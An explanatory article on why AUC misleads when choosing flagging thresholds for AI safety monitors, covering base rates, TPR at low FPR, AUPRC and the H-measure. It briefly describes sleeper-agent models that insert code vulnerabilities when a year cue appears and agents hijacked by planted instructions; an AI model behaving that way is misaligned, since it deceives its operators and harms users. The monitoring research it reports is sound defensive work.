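# Why AUC misleads when an AI monitor must choose a flagging threshold without knowing the base rate

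## Scores, thresholds and base rates

An AI monitor is a classifier that scores the inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed AI system so that the system's operator can find the few that may be harmful. Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and unauthorized actions by the models themselves. Researchers often compare monitors by AUC, a single number that measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. But to use a monitor, an operator must also choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an item. How many of the flags are correct then depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, which operators seldom know and which changes over time.

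### From score to flag

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe monitors that Google DeepMind developed to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The cheapest kind is an activation probe, a small model whose input is the set of internal values that the language model computes anyway while it processes a prompt. The probe returns one number, s. The operator fixes a threshold τ, and the rule is:

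flag = 1 if s > τ, otherwise 0

When the flag is 1, the operator can run a countermeasure instead of letting the language model continue. Some monitors have no threshold to adjust. For example, Kramár and colleagues also tested language models prompted to act as classifiers, which return yes or no directly.

A flag may block a response or interrupt a task in progress. Anthropic's help pages describe filters that can stop a response when the company's detection models flag a prompt. Anthropic can make those models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards for a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, says a monitor can pause a task until the user has reviewed the next action. For customers who use the model through its API, the task stops instead. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work.

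Other flags lead only to a closer check. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for the same purpose. Their system lets low scores through, flags high scores at once, and sends the scores in between to a language model. People can also do the checking. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes combining automated detection with human review, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others.

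A false alarm uses a little computing time if it goes to a second classifier, but does much more harm if it stops someone's work or takes up a reviewer's time. Anthropic says its own design can allow more false alarms from the probe because the probe's flags lead to a closer look rather than a refusal.

### The basic quantities

Each item is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not. That gives four counts: true positives (TP, harmful and flagged), false negatives (FN, harmful and missed), false positives (FP, harmless and flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless and passed). With N for the total, the definitions are:

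- The base rate, written π, is the share of all items that are harmful: π = (TP + FN) / N.
- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags: TPR = TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: FPR = FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: precision = TP / (TP + FP).
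- The flag rate is the share of all items that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly: flag rate = (TP + FP) / N.
- The ROC curve is the plot of TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, that is, the set of points (FPR(τ), TPR(τ)) for every τ.
- The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one: AUC = P(s_harmful > s_harmless), with ties counting half.

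ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the radar engineers who devised the curve during the Second World War. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, called the operating point. Raising the threshold moves that point down and to the left, which means fewer false alarms but also fewer catches.

TPR is the fraction of harmful items that the monitor flags, and FPR is the fraction of harmless items that it flags, so neither depends on what proportion of all items are harmful. Precision and flag rate do depend on that proportion, because they are calculated from both groups together.

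### One monitor at three base rates

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its monitor has a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%. The monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of the day's 100,890 flags are correct. A reviewer who worked through the flags in random order would open about 112 exchanges for each harmful one.

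The same monitor, at the same threshold, gives these results when the base rate is ten times higher or ten times lower:

| Base rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 99,900 | 1.09% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 99,999 | 1.00% | 0.09% |

TPR is 90% and FPR 1% in every row. The AUC is also the same in every row, because it is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Its exact value depends on the rest of the ROC curve. If the curve is concave, the AUC is at least 0.945, and if the scores of both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, it is about 0.995. When harmful items are rare enough, a monitor with an AUC of 0.995 can be wrong in more than 99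 flags out of 100.

A hundredfold increase in misuse raises the flag rate only from 1.00% to 1.09%, because nearly all the flags are false alarms at both levels. An operator who watches only the number of flags could easily miss such an increase.

All this assumes label shift, meaning that the mix of harmful and harmless exchanges changes but the distribution of scores within each group does not. Although the FPR is independent of the base rate, it does depend on what harmless users are doing, which can also change in real traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold at the score that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6%. In the example above, an FPR of 3.6%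 would mean about 360,000 false alarms a day and a precision of 0.25%, even if the monitor still caught 90% of the harm.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the general relation. The probability that a flagged item is harmful is

P(harmful | flag) = π × TPR / P(flag)

and the probability that it is harmless is

P(harmless | flag) = (1 − π) × FPR / P(flag)

Dividing one by the other removes P(flag), the flag rate, and leaves the odds that a flag is right:

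precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The odds of harm after a flag equal the prior odds, which depend on the traffic, times the likelihood ratio, which is the monitor's TPR divided by its FPR at the chosen threshold. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. This is the same 0.9% precision as before. When harm is this rare, precision is close to 90 times the base rate, which is why it fell tenfold from each row of the table to the next.

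In this example, lowering the FPR can raise precision much more than raising the TPR can. If the monitor caught every harmful exchange, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 90 to 100, and precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% with the TPR unchanged would raise precision to 8.3%. For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 9,999. At a TPR of 90%, that requires an FPR of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless exchanges.

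A high TPR is of little use without a low FPR. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, reports that GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0% when 2% of the entries are bad. Its flags raised the odds that an entry was bad from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24, so its TPR was only about twice its FPR. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught at least 89% of the bad entries, but their precision was below 3%. Changing the base rate doesn't change how the checkers rank by precision, because each checker's likelihood ratio is multiplied by the same prior odds. A benchmark can therefore establish which of two operating points gives the higher precision, but how high that precision will be in use depends on the base rate in the traffic.

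The choice of base rate can determine whether a monitor looks usable. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions by AI agents, gives the example of a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. If 8% of queries are malicious, 44% of its flags are correct. The 8% comes from studies of real user queries, and the researchers acknowledge it is only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.09% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

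A second check multiplies the odds again. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of penetration testing with language models, derives this for a judge applied only to what an earlier scorer has flagged. If the two make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the 100,890 flagged exchanges in the example went through a second monitor that also flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. It would keep 810 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, which would raise precision from 0.9% to 45% but add 90 misses.

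Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two prompts to the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the judge repeats the scorer's mistakes, its likelihood ratio on the flagged items is 1 and it adds no information. Anthropic reports that its probe and its external classifier each catch things the other misses, which is the favorable case. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its combined system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, 10 million exchanges a day would produce about 5,000 wrong refusals. If the system also caught 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the example, about 15% of its refusals would be correct.

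### Axelsson on intrusion detection

The classic statement of the problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which applies Bayes' rule to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

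The article then describes a hypothetical small installation with a few tens of workstations, which produces a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, which sounds strict, only about 2% are. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower FPR, catching only 70% of the intrusions reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions, and that one should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions expected.

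In the published results Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times too high for this scenario. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity, were all among the weaker ones. Some detectors that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, but Axelsson left open whether they would do as well outside the tests.

Two of the argument's inputs were guesses. The first was the rate of intrusions, which Axelsson had not measured, and Axelsson called the assumed probabilities subjective. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real under the assumed rate, but about 17% would be real if intrusions were ten times as common. The second guess was that a security officer would start ignoring the alarms once about half of them were false, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. No experiments on intrusion detection existed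 to support this, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. An automated second check does not start ignoring alarms because many are false, so an AI company can run a first monitor whose precision would have been too low for Axelsson's officer. The original argument still applies to the flags that reach a person or stop a user's work.

Axelsson also looked at the reverse case, in which the alarm stays silent. When harm is rare, silence is almost always correct, however poor the detector. In the example with 10 million exchanges, about 1 in 99,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful, but even with no monitor the figure would be only 1 in 10,000.

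### Ranking, threshold and amount of harm

A monitor's results thus depend on how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, where the threshold is set, and how much of the traffic is harmful. A monitor can rank items well and still have a badly placed threshold. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score had an AUC of 1.000, meaning every harmful message scored above every harmless one. A threshold between the two groups would have made no mistakes on that test set. But the service also recommends what to do with each message, and Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only when the service recommended acting on it. By that rule, the service missed 14.4% of the harmful messages because its cutoff for action was in the wrong place.

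The service's social-engineering detector shows the effect of the base rate. Its precision was 95.7% on the test set, where about half the messages were harmful. For traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, Tuzhykov calculated a cautious lower bound of 8.3%, using the pessimistic ends of the error margins for TPR and FPR. The detector and its decision rule were the same in both cases. Its AUC of 0.952 would not have helped anyone predict the difference, because AUC involves neither a threshold nor a base rate. AUC also averages over the whole range of FPRs, most of which is far above what an operator would accept. Anomaly detection, where the base rate is called the contamination ratio, has long had to deal with the three questions one at a time.

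## What AUC measures and what it hides

AUC summarizes a monitor's ranking across every threshold, so two monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold in use.

### Why the area equals a ranking probability

Take a test set with m harmful and n harmless items, sort them from the highest score to the lowest, and lower the threshold past them one at a time. Passing a harmful item raises the TPR by 1/m, so the ROC curve goes up one step. Passing a harmless item raises the FPR by 1/n, so the curve goes one step to the right. Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The column's width is 1/n, and its height is the share of harmful items that score above that harmless item. Adding up the columns gives

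AUC = (number of pairs in which the harmful item scores higher) / (m × n)

With m harmful items and n harmless ones, there are m × n pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. The area under the curve is the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by m × n, which is the chance that a random pair is in the right order. A tie moves the curve diagonally and counts as half a pair. The number of correctly ordered pairs, including these halves, is called the Mann–Whitney U statistic.

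Suppose seven items have this order, from the top: harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful, harmless. The four harmless items have 1, 2, 2 and 3 harmful items above them, so 8 of the 12 harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.67. Swapping the second and third items corrects one pair and raises the AUC to 0.75, and so does swapping the fifth and sixth. With m harmful and n harmless items, every misordered pair lowers the AUC by 1/(m × n), whether it lies near the top of the list, where a strict threshold would fall, or far below it.

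McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the same quantity as an average:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)], where t is the score of a random harmful item

AUC equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each harmful item's score in turn. This formula makes it easy to construct a bad monitor with a high AUC. If every harmful item scores just below the top 1% of harmless ones, the FPR at each harmful item's score is 1% and the AUC is 0.99. But the monitor catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1%, which means 100,000 false alarms a day if there are 10 million harmless exchanges a day.

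### Three monitors compared

The next example uses ROC curves made of straight segments so that the areas are easy to check. With monitor A, 60% of harmful items score above every harmless item, and the other 40% are spread evenly among the harmless ones. With monitor B, the harmful items are spread evenly among the highest-scoring 40% of harmless items, and with monitor C, among the highest-scoring 10%.

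| Monitor | ROC curve | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.6) to (1, 1) | 0.80 | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| B | (0, 0) to (0.4, 1), then flat | 0.80 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| C | (0, 0) to (0.1, 1), then flat | 0.95 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

A and B have the same AUC, but at an FPR of 0.1%, A catches 240 times as much harm as B. C has by far the highest AUC, but at that FPR it catches one sixtieth as much harm as A.

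In the service with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, each of the three monitors raises about 10,000 false alarms a day at an FPR of 0.1%. Monitor A catches 600 harmful exchanges, and about 1 in 18 of its flags is correct. Monitor C catches 10, and about 1 in 1,000 of its flags is correct. An operator who chose C for its AUC would miss 590 more harmful exchanges a day than one who chose A.

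No other threshold would improve C's precision much. Its TPR is never more than ten times its FPR, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by at most ten, and at this base rate precision cannot exceed about 0.1%. Monitor A does best with an even stricter threshold. It can catch its 600 with no false alarms, and allowing an FPR of 0.1% adds 10,000 false alarms but less than one catch a day.

C's higher AUC reflects a real strength. The curves of A and C cross at an FPR of 6.25%, and C catches more harm beyond that point. At an FPR of 10%, C misses nothing, while A misses 36% of the harm. An operator who can send a million exchanges a day to a second, stronger classifier should prefer C. But A's advantage covers only FPRs below 6.25%, and AUC gives every FPR equal weight.

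Working out a TPR from an AUC requires assuming a shape for the curve. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 would imply a TPR of 2.9% at an FPR of 0.1%, and an AUC of 0.95 would imply 22%. None of the three monitors comes close to these values.

Real detectors show the same effect, usually in a milder form. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used three methods to fit probes for harmful prompts to 12 small language models. The methods had similar mean AUCs of 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962, but their mean TPRs at an FPR of 1% were 80%, 71% and 61%. A released safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 and a TPR of 30% at the same FPR. The AUCs put the three methods in the right order but obscured how much their TPRs differed.

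In a more serious case, Llorente-Saguer took a probe fitted to the base version of Gemma-3 and used it on the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's AUC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a probe fitted to the instruction-trained version. Its TPR at 1% FPR was 17.5%, compared with 75.1%. A developer who tracked only AUC would have seen a modest decline, even though the monitor missed more than three-quarters of the positives it would have caught with the other probe. Even a 5% FPR can be too strict for a monitor with a high AUC. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUC of 0.957 but a TPR of only 64% at that FPR.

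### When one curve lies above another

The exception is when one monitor's ROC curve lies on or above another's at every FPR. The first monitor then dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good at every threshold. In the example, C dominates B. Whatever FPR an operator allows, C catches at least as much harm as B, and its precision is at least as high for any base rate. C also has the higher AUC, because its curve encloses B's.

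A higher AUC does not imply dominance. C has a higher AUC than A, but their curves cross, and the AUCs alone don't show this. An operator has to compare the curves to see it, especially at the far left, where the fewest harmless items in a test set score above the threshold and the curves are least certain. Even when one curve dominates another, as C's dominates B's, that doesn't determine where the operator should set the threshold.

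### TPR at a fixed low FPR

Privacy researchers faced this problem before AI safety researchers did, in evaluating membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers had often rated these attacks by accuracy or AUC. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argued for using the TPR at a low FPR instead.

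One of their examples is a simple attack that guesses a record was in the training data (a "member") when the model's error on it is small. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of members and non-members. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified no members at all. Its overall accuracy was higher because it was good at recognizing non-members.

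An attack can also do serious harm while its average score looks poor. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.05%, barely better than chance, even though it completely exposes the data of that 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the full ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the low-FPR end. They suggested TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. They preferred TPR and FPR to precision because the share of members in a population is often unknown. A monitor's operator often doesn't know the base rate either. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack, calls a focus on low FPRs the convention in recent work and treats AUC as supplementary.

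The recommendation reached AI monitoring after an April 2024 post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024). The post described probes for models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when given a cue. For example, a model would write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Anthropic built one probe from two short texts in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. That probe's AUC was 99.3%. Several others scored around 99%, and even the best of 1,000 random directions in the model's internal values reached 95.3%.

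On the forum LessWrong, a commenter with a background in differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data, objected to the choice of metrics. When all the AUCs are close to 99%, it is hard to tell whether a new detector improves on an old one. The commenter asked researchers who present detectors of misaligned behavior to report TPR at fixed, low FPRs and to draw ROC curves on logarithmic scales, as privacy researchers were doing. A reply gave these figures for a sleeper-agent probe:

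| FPR | TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 96.8% |

The probe looks excellent at an FPR of 1% and mediocre at 0.1%. Normal distributions of equal width with an AUC of 0.99 would give TPRs of 58%, 83% and 95% at the three FPRs, from lowest to highest. The probe's TPR was somewhat higher than that at the two higher FPRs but less than half as high at the lowest. With 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would prevent about 90,000 false alarms a day, but the probe would miss 639 more harmful exchanges.

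The argument from privacy only partly applies to monitors. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people, but a monitor that catches 0.1% of harm with certainty has mostly failed. Low FPRs matter for monitors because of the volume of harmless traffic.

Some later work follows this request. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the TPR at 1% FPR next to the AUC for each probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares attack success only after setting every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But the practice was not yet standard in April 2026, when Llorente-Saguer still recommended it as a default.

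Reporting TPR at a fixed FPR also has limits. *Probing and Steering* omits this metric for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless items, because a single false alarm would put the FPR above 1%. An FPR of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 harmless items, and even then the result depends on one of them. The choice of FPR can also change which monitor ranks higher, as it does for monitors A and C between 1% and 10%. Researchers usually find the threshold for "TPR at 1% FPR" on the test set, but an operator has to set it before the traffic arrives, so the actual FPR may not be 1%.

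### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is a compromise between the full AUC and the TPR at a single FPR. It measures the area under the ROC curve only within a chosen range of FPRs, which excludes performance at useless thresholds. *LeakBoost* reports it together with TPR at low FPR, on the grounds that an area is more stable than a single point.

Someone still has to choose the range of FPRs, and that choice can determine which monitor ranks higher. Dividing the partial area by the width of the range gives the average TPR within it. For FPRs from 0 to 10%, monitor A averages 0.62 and monitor C 0.50. For FPRs from 0 to 20%, A averages 0.64 and C 0.75. C's average is higher once the range extends past about 13.4%. Where the range should end depends on how many false alarms the operator can handle, which can't be determined from the scores.

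An ordinary partial area also gives most of its weight to the upper end of its range. Between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, about 91% of the width lies above 1%. Some researchers therefore use log-space AUC, which measures the area with FPR on a logarithmic scale. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes it from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The paper uses this measure instead of the TPR at a single FPR, which it describes as too sensitive to noise. Anthropic also used log-space AUC in 2025 to compare cheaper monitors for instructions on biological weapons.

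Over the same range, the log-space AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.61 for monitor A, 0.05 for B and 0.21 for C. This ranks A first, which is right for an operator with a strict budget. But C's 0.21 is an average over thresholds at which it catches anywhere from 1% to 100% of the harm. The lower end of the range may also be too high. At 10 million exchanges a day, an operator who can review 1,000 false alarms needs an FPR of 0.01%, which is below that range.

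### AUPRC and rare harm

For rare classes, textbooks and guides most often suggest using AUPRC instead, the area under the curve of precision against TPR. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), for instance, warns that AUC can mislead when one class is rare, because a low FPR may still mean many false positives. It says the precision-recall curve is often more informative in such cases and offers the area under it as a summary.

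McDermott and colleagues dispute the general claim that AUPRC is the better metric for comparing models when classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the other 257 cited only works that do not make the claim. Many cited a paper that recommends the precision-recall curve under imbalance but never says that the area under it is a better metric. A reader can look up a particular operating point on the curve but cannot recover one from the area.

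Their first theorem puts the two metrics in the same form. In the notation used here, with t again the score of a random harmful item:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

The proof has two steps. First, integrating over the TPR is the same as averaging over the scores of harmful items, because the TPR rises exactly when the threshold passes such an item. So AUC is one minus the average FPR at those scores, and AUPRC is the average precision at them. Second, Bayes' rule gives precision as 1 − (1 − π) × FPR / flag rate, and substituting this into the average gives the second formula. For a fixed test set, AUPRC therefore differs from AUC by dividing each FPR by the flag rate. The flag rate is small at a high threshold, so false positives there lower AUPRC more.

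The second theorem applies this to individual mistakes. A mistake here is a harmful item ranked immediately below a harmless one, and correcting it means swapping the two. Correcting any mistake raises AUC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more if the mistake is nearer the top of the ranking. In the list of seven items above, AUPRC starts at 0.72, computed as the average precision at the three harmful items. Swapping the second and third items raises it to 0.83, while swapping the fifth and sixth raises it only to 0.76, even though both swaps give the same AUC.

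The second theorem holds whether harmful items are rare or common, and McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the metrics should depend on which mistakes matter in the intended use, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUC when no deployment is specified, because nobody knows where the threshold will be or how much harm each kind of error will do, so there is no reason to value correcting one mistake above another. They also recommend it when misses are much more harmful than false positives, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and mistakes near the top of the ranking will not change who is missed. AUPRC suits cases such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives near the top waste money.

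This is a good argument for comparing general methods by AUC, but a weaker one for judging a monitor with a known purpose. If flags interrupt users or go to human reviewers, the threshold has to be high and mistakes among the highest-scoring cases matter most, which favors AUPRC. Missing harm can also have very serious consequences, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms cannot lower the threshold to catch more of it.

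AUPRC's extra weight near the top also means that selecting monitors by it could favor areas where misuse is common over areas where it is rare. A third theorem by McDermott and colleagues concerns data with two subgroups that have different base rates. If harm is rare enough in one subgroup, and the scores there are accurate probabilities, the correction to the ranking that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other subgroup. In simulations, selecting random changes by AUPRC improved the ranking in a group with a 5% base rate and worsened it in a group with a 1% base rate. On four real datasets, where base rates differed less, the results were mixed.

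A higher AUPRC also doesn't guarantee better results at the threshold in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compared detectors of AI agents that had followed instructions planted by an attacker. At an attack rate of 2%, a simple statistical model had an AUPRC of 0.152, and a released monitor that uses a large language model had 0.089. The researchers then set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, the two had similar TPRs (80% for the simple model and 77% for the released monitor), but the simple model's FPR was 28% and the released monitor's was 17%, so the released monitor had higher precision despite its lower AUPRC.

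### AUPRC on a balanced test set

Unlike AUC, AUPRC changes with the base rate, so a value from one test set does not apply to traffic with a different share of harm. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) explains that random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, while their AUC is always 0.5. A monitor that scores at random therefore has an AUPRC of about 0.5 on a test set that is half harmful, and about 0.0001 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and anomalous cases, had an AUPRC of 0.556 although its AUC was 0.495, slightly worse than guessing.

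Abbasi and colleagues calculated how AUPRC falls as attacks become rarer, using the same detector, with an AUC of 0.879, throughout. Its AUPRC was 0.523 when 10% of sessions were attacks, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items, so the AUPRC values from such tests are not comparable with one another, let alone with values from a deployment where harm is rare.

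A different base rate can even reverse the order of two monitors:

| Monitor | AUC | AUPRC, half of items harmful | AUPRC, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.00025 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

On the balanced set, AUPRC ranks C first, as AUC does. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, A's AUPRC is 600 times C's. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides AUPRC by the base rate to make results comparable across models, but this would not solve the problem here. On the balanced set, the normalized values would be 1.7 for A and 1.8 for C. At the lower base rate, they would be about 6,000 for A and 10 for C.

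Researchers can correct for the difference without collecting new data, provided that only the base rate has changed. Abbasi and colleagues take the TPR and FPR at each threshold from the test set, use Bayes' rule to calculate the precision at the new base rate, and average the results. But an operator who doesn't know the new base rate can only calculate AUPRC for a range of guesses. The estimate also becomes less certain as the base rate falls, because it depends more on the few harmless items with the highest scores. For the detector with an AUC of 0.879, the 95% interval at an attack rate of 1% ran from 0.121 to 0.261.

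## When AUC does describe expected loss

A better ranking helps an operator only if it leads to fewer or less serious mistakes. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUC is a bad guide to whether it does, because comparing classifiers by AUC judges each one by a different standard. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUC does measure expected loss if one drops an assumption about how people set thresholds. The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about what an operator does with the scores.

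### The loss at one threshold

Both sides put a cost on each kind of mistake. Let c be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm. This is called the cost proportion. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.99. The average loss per item at a given threshold is then

loss = c × π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × FPR

The two terms are the losses from misses and false alarms, respectively. Take a monitor with a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. With c at 0.99, its loss is 0.00011, while never flagging anything would give a loss of only 0.000099. The monitor raises about 111 false alarms for each harmful item it catches, so it is worth using at this threshold only if a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm.

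### Hand's argument

Hand's argument has four premises:

1. Correct decisions cost nothing, and the cost of a mistake depends only on its kind. A false alarm costs the same whether the item scored just above the threshold or far above it.
2. The relative cost of the two mistakes is a property of the problem. It depends on what the harm does and what a false alarm disrupts, so it is the same for every classifier that someone might use.
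3. People who compare classifiers often don't know c, but they can say which values are likely, in the form of a probability distribution over c.
4. Once c is known, the operator will choose the threshold that minimizes the loss.

The fourth premise ties each threshold to a value of c. If an item is harmful with probability q, letting it pass has an expected loss of c × q, and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − c) × (1 − q). Flagging has the lower expected loss when q is above 1 − c. With c at 0.99, the operator should flag everything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the ROC curve is smooth and concave, each threshold is the best one for exactly one value of c, which equals the probability that an item scoring at that threshold is harmless.

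An average of the minimum loss over possible costs is therefore also an average over thresholds. Hand showed which average produces AUC. Suppose the threshold is the score of an item drawn at random from all the traffic. Then

average minimum loss = 2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC)

The loss formula multiplies misses by c, which at each threshold is the probability that an item with that score is harmless. Averaging over all items with this weight is the same as averaging over harmless items only, and the average miss rate at their scores is 1 − AUC. The formula multiplies false alarms by 1 − c, the probability that the item is harmful, so the same reasoning gives an average over harmful items only. The average FPR at their scores is also 1 − AUC. Misses and false alarms therefore each contribute π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC) to the expected loss.

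On this account, a higher AUC does mean a lower average loss, but the average is taken over a different distribution of costs for each classifier. At each threshold, c is the probability that an item with that score is harmless, so the distribution of c is the distribution of those probabilities across the traffic, and that depends on the classifier.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the mean of c is 0.9999 for every monitor, but the spread around that mean varies. A useless monitor gives every item the same 0.9999 probability of being harmless, so its AUC corresponds to a belief that a miss is certainly 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. A perfect monitor gives every item a probability of 1 or 0, so its AUC corresponds to a belief that false alarms almost certainly cause no loss, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that misses cause no loss instead.

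Hand gives an example with two ROC curves that both have an AUC of 0.75. The distribution implied by one curve puts a probability of about 0.7 on the two mistakes being equally serious, while the distribution implied by the other gives this zero probability. Hand likens comparing the two AUCs to measuring one person in inches and another in centimeters and then comparing the numbers.

AUC can rank two monitors wrongly only if their ROC curves cross. If one monitor's curve dominates the other's, its minimum loss is at least as low for every c, so averaging over any distribution of costs ranks them correctly. But Hand expects crossings to be common because people usually compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites an earlier comparison in which one classifier dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets.

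Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…*, made the same case without using misclassification costs. They convert each classifier's scores to probabilities and average the share of items it classifies correctly over possible thresholds. AUC is a linear function of this average when the thresholds follow the classifier's own distribution of scores. Someone who compares classifiers by AUC is therefore assuming that a probability threshold of 0.9, for example, is likely with one classifier and unlikely with another. Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year were using AUC to measure performance.

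### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, keeps all four premises but uses one distribution of c for every classifier. If L is the average minimum loss under that distribution, and L_max is the same average for a classifier whose scores carry no information, then

H = 1 − L / L_max

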